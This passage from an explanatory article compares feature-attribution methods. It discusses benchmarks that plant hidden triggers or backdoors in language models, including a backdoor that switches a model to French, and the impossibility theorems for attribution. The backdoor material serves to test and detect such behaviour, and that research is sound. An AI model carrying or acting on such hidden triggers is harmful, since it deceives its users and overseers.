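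| KernelSHAP | 0.013 ± 0.077 | 0.135 ± 0.168 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 ± 0.138 | 0.040 ± 0.239 |

The methods may have detected the trigger in the first version despite its low shares, because a prompt can contain many other tokens (words or parts of words) whose small scores add up. If the trigger scores 5 and 98 other tokens score 0.6 each, the trigger's share is 0.078, although its score is more than eight times as high as any other. Reporting the trigger's rank among the tokens would show whether a user could find it.

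Ablation has an advantage in tests where one word decides the response. Suppose the output is 10 whenever the trigger is present, and without the trigger, another word b raises the output from 0 to 4. Removing b while the trigger is present changes nothing, so ablation gives the trigger all the credit. The Shapley calculation also includes b's effect without the trigger, so the trigger gets 8 of the 10 and b gets 2. Both calculations are correct, but the test counts the credit for b as an error. More generally, the planted behaviour is a change that occurs when one word is added or removed, which is what ablation measures.

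Lee and colleagues attribute the low shares for LIME and KernelSHAP to non-linearity. But if the response depended on the trigger alone, it would be a linear function of which words are present, and both methods could fit it perfectly. Too few samples may again be part of the reason, since KernelSHAP makes only 25 model evaluations by default, which is too few to determine the scores of 100 tokens.

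### Interpolating between tokens

Integrated Gradients has a different problem with text. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the method follows a straight line from the baseline's embedding to the token's. The points in between do not represent any token, so training has not determined how the model should respond to them. The same problem occurred with clients halfway between "young" and "old", but a language model has thousands of tokens instead of two categories.

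The baseline can also be unlike the inputs the model was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained to predict the next token have no learned representation of an absent token, so they have not learned to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information. The paper instead uses a model trained to fill in masked tokens and takes the mask as the baseline. Both ends of the path then consist of embeddings used in training, but the points between them still do not represent any token.

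### How stable the ranking is

The five methods rank in the same order for both versions of the language model, which Lee and colleagues describe as a consistent ranking. For the first version, though, the standard deviations are larger than most of the differences between methods. If they measure variation between prompts, the averages still support most of the order, because there are many prompts. The exception is LIME and KernelSHAP, whose averages differ by only 0.005, which could be chance.

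The ranking is of little use for a single prompt. If the two shares varied independently and followed normal distributions, ablation would give the trigger a larger share than Shapley value sampling in only about 57% of cases. The two versions also have the same base model and trigger word, so their agreement is weak evidence about other models.

### Planted behaviour in other and larger models

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues have also used planted behaviours to test explanations. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), they set out criteria for a reliable benchmark and use hidden triggers, or backdoors, to meet them. They warn that the results also depend on how the tester processes the scores and which output the method explains.

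*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested attribution to training examples instead of input features, and found that the choice of output to explain mattered greatly. One method was used to find the training examples responsible for a backdoor. Its precision, averaged over all cut-offs, was 0.872 when it explained the score of the answer, but 0.481 when it explained the loss on the whole response. The overall pattern was the same on two larger models, Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

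*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews so that a language model would learn to use them as a shortcut. The paper's proposed method, which follows the attention heads whose activity directly changes the prediction, separated the names from other words better than the other attribution methods it was compared with.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a planted backdoor that makes a model switch to French. It multiplies gradients by the activity of features inside the model to estimate, with little compute, the effect of removing them. The paper warns that features in late layers can score highly because they help produce French text, even if changing them does not control the backdoor, so it uses these scores only alongside direct interventions.

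*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients with ablation effects in Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, without planting anything in the models. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests this is because most tokens have scores close to zero, where noise matters more. The ablation effects are measured on the model itself, so the disagreement cannot come from the model failing to learn an intended rule.

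### The impossibility theorems

Even correct scores may not answer a user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, under general conditions, complete and linear attribution methods cannot guarantee better answers than guessing when users ask how a model behaves near one input. For example, a user might ask whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan.

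Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values are both complete and linear. The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough that, whatever shape the model has near the input, it can continue in different straight pieces further away, as ReLU networks can. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

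Three models of a loan score show why this causes a problem. Each depends only on income x, and the applicant has x = 5:

| Model | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 5 | Slope at x = 5 | Any complete method, baseline 0 | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ReLU(x − 4) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B: 0.5x − 1.5 ReLU(x − 4) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| C: 3 − 0.75x + 1.75 ReLU(x − 4) | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 5 |

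A higher income raises model A's output and lowers model B's, yet income has the same score on both. Models A and C have identical outputs for every income above 4, but income's score is positive on A and negative on C. A complete method's score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 5, and a network's outputs between those points can take almost any values. Adding inputs that have no effect would not change this, because linearity keeps income's score the same.

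Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for any rule that turns an attribution score into a yes-or-no answer, such as "a positive score means that raising the input raises the output". Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models for which the answer is yes, and specificity the lowest among those for which it is no. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

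Tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½ = 1.

This result covers the worst case, but the problem can also be common. One example is the family of curves y = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the score has the opposite sign to the slope whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

The researchers also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They found the correct answers by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the trained network, which avoids the blame problem. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but they also performed close to chance on images.

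The scores in the table are still correct. On model B, income contributed 1 point compared with having no income. But it would be a mistake to use that score to advise the applicant to earn more.

The expected scores in XAI-Units' cancellation and interaction tests are complete and linear, so the theorem also applies to a method that passes every small test. A method that returned such scores on every possible network would still give income the same score on models A and B. More tests of this kind would not help, because they check the method and the user learns nothing new about the network from them.

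### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether half a unit more income would help the applicant, we can run each model at x = 5.5. Model A's output rises from 1 to 1.5, while model B's falls from 1 to 0.5.

It takes more runs to check that no change within a range affects the output. Suppose the output cannot change by more than L per unit of input. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, then n random queries detect this with a probability of at least

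$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and they never report an effect that does not exist. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, with the same limits, checking whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 model runs to reach a probability above 90%. More efficient search methods exist, but it is unclear which questions they provably work for.
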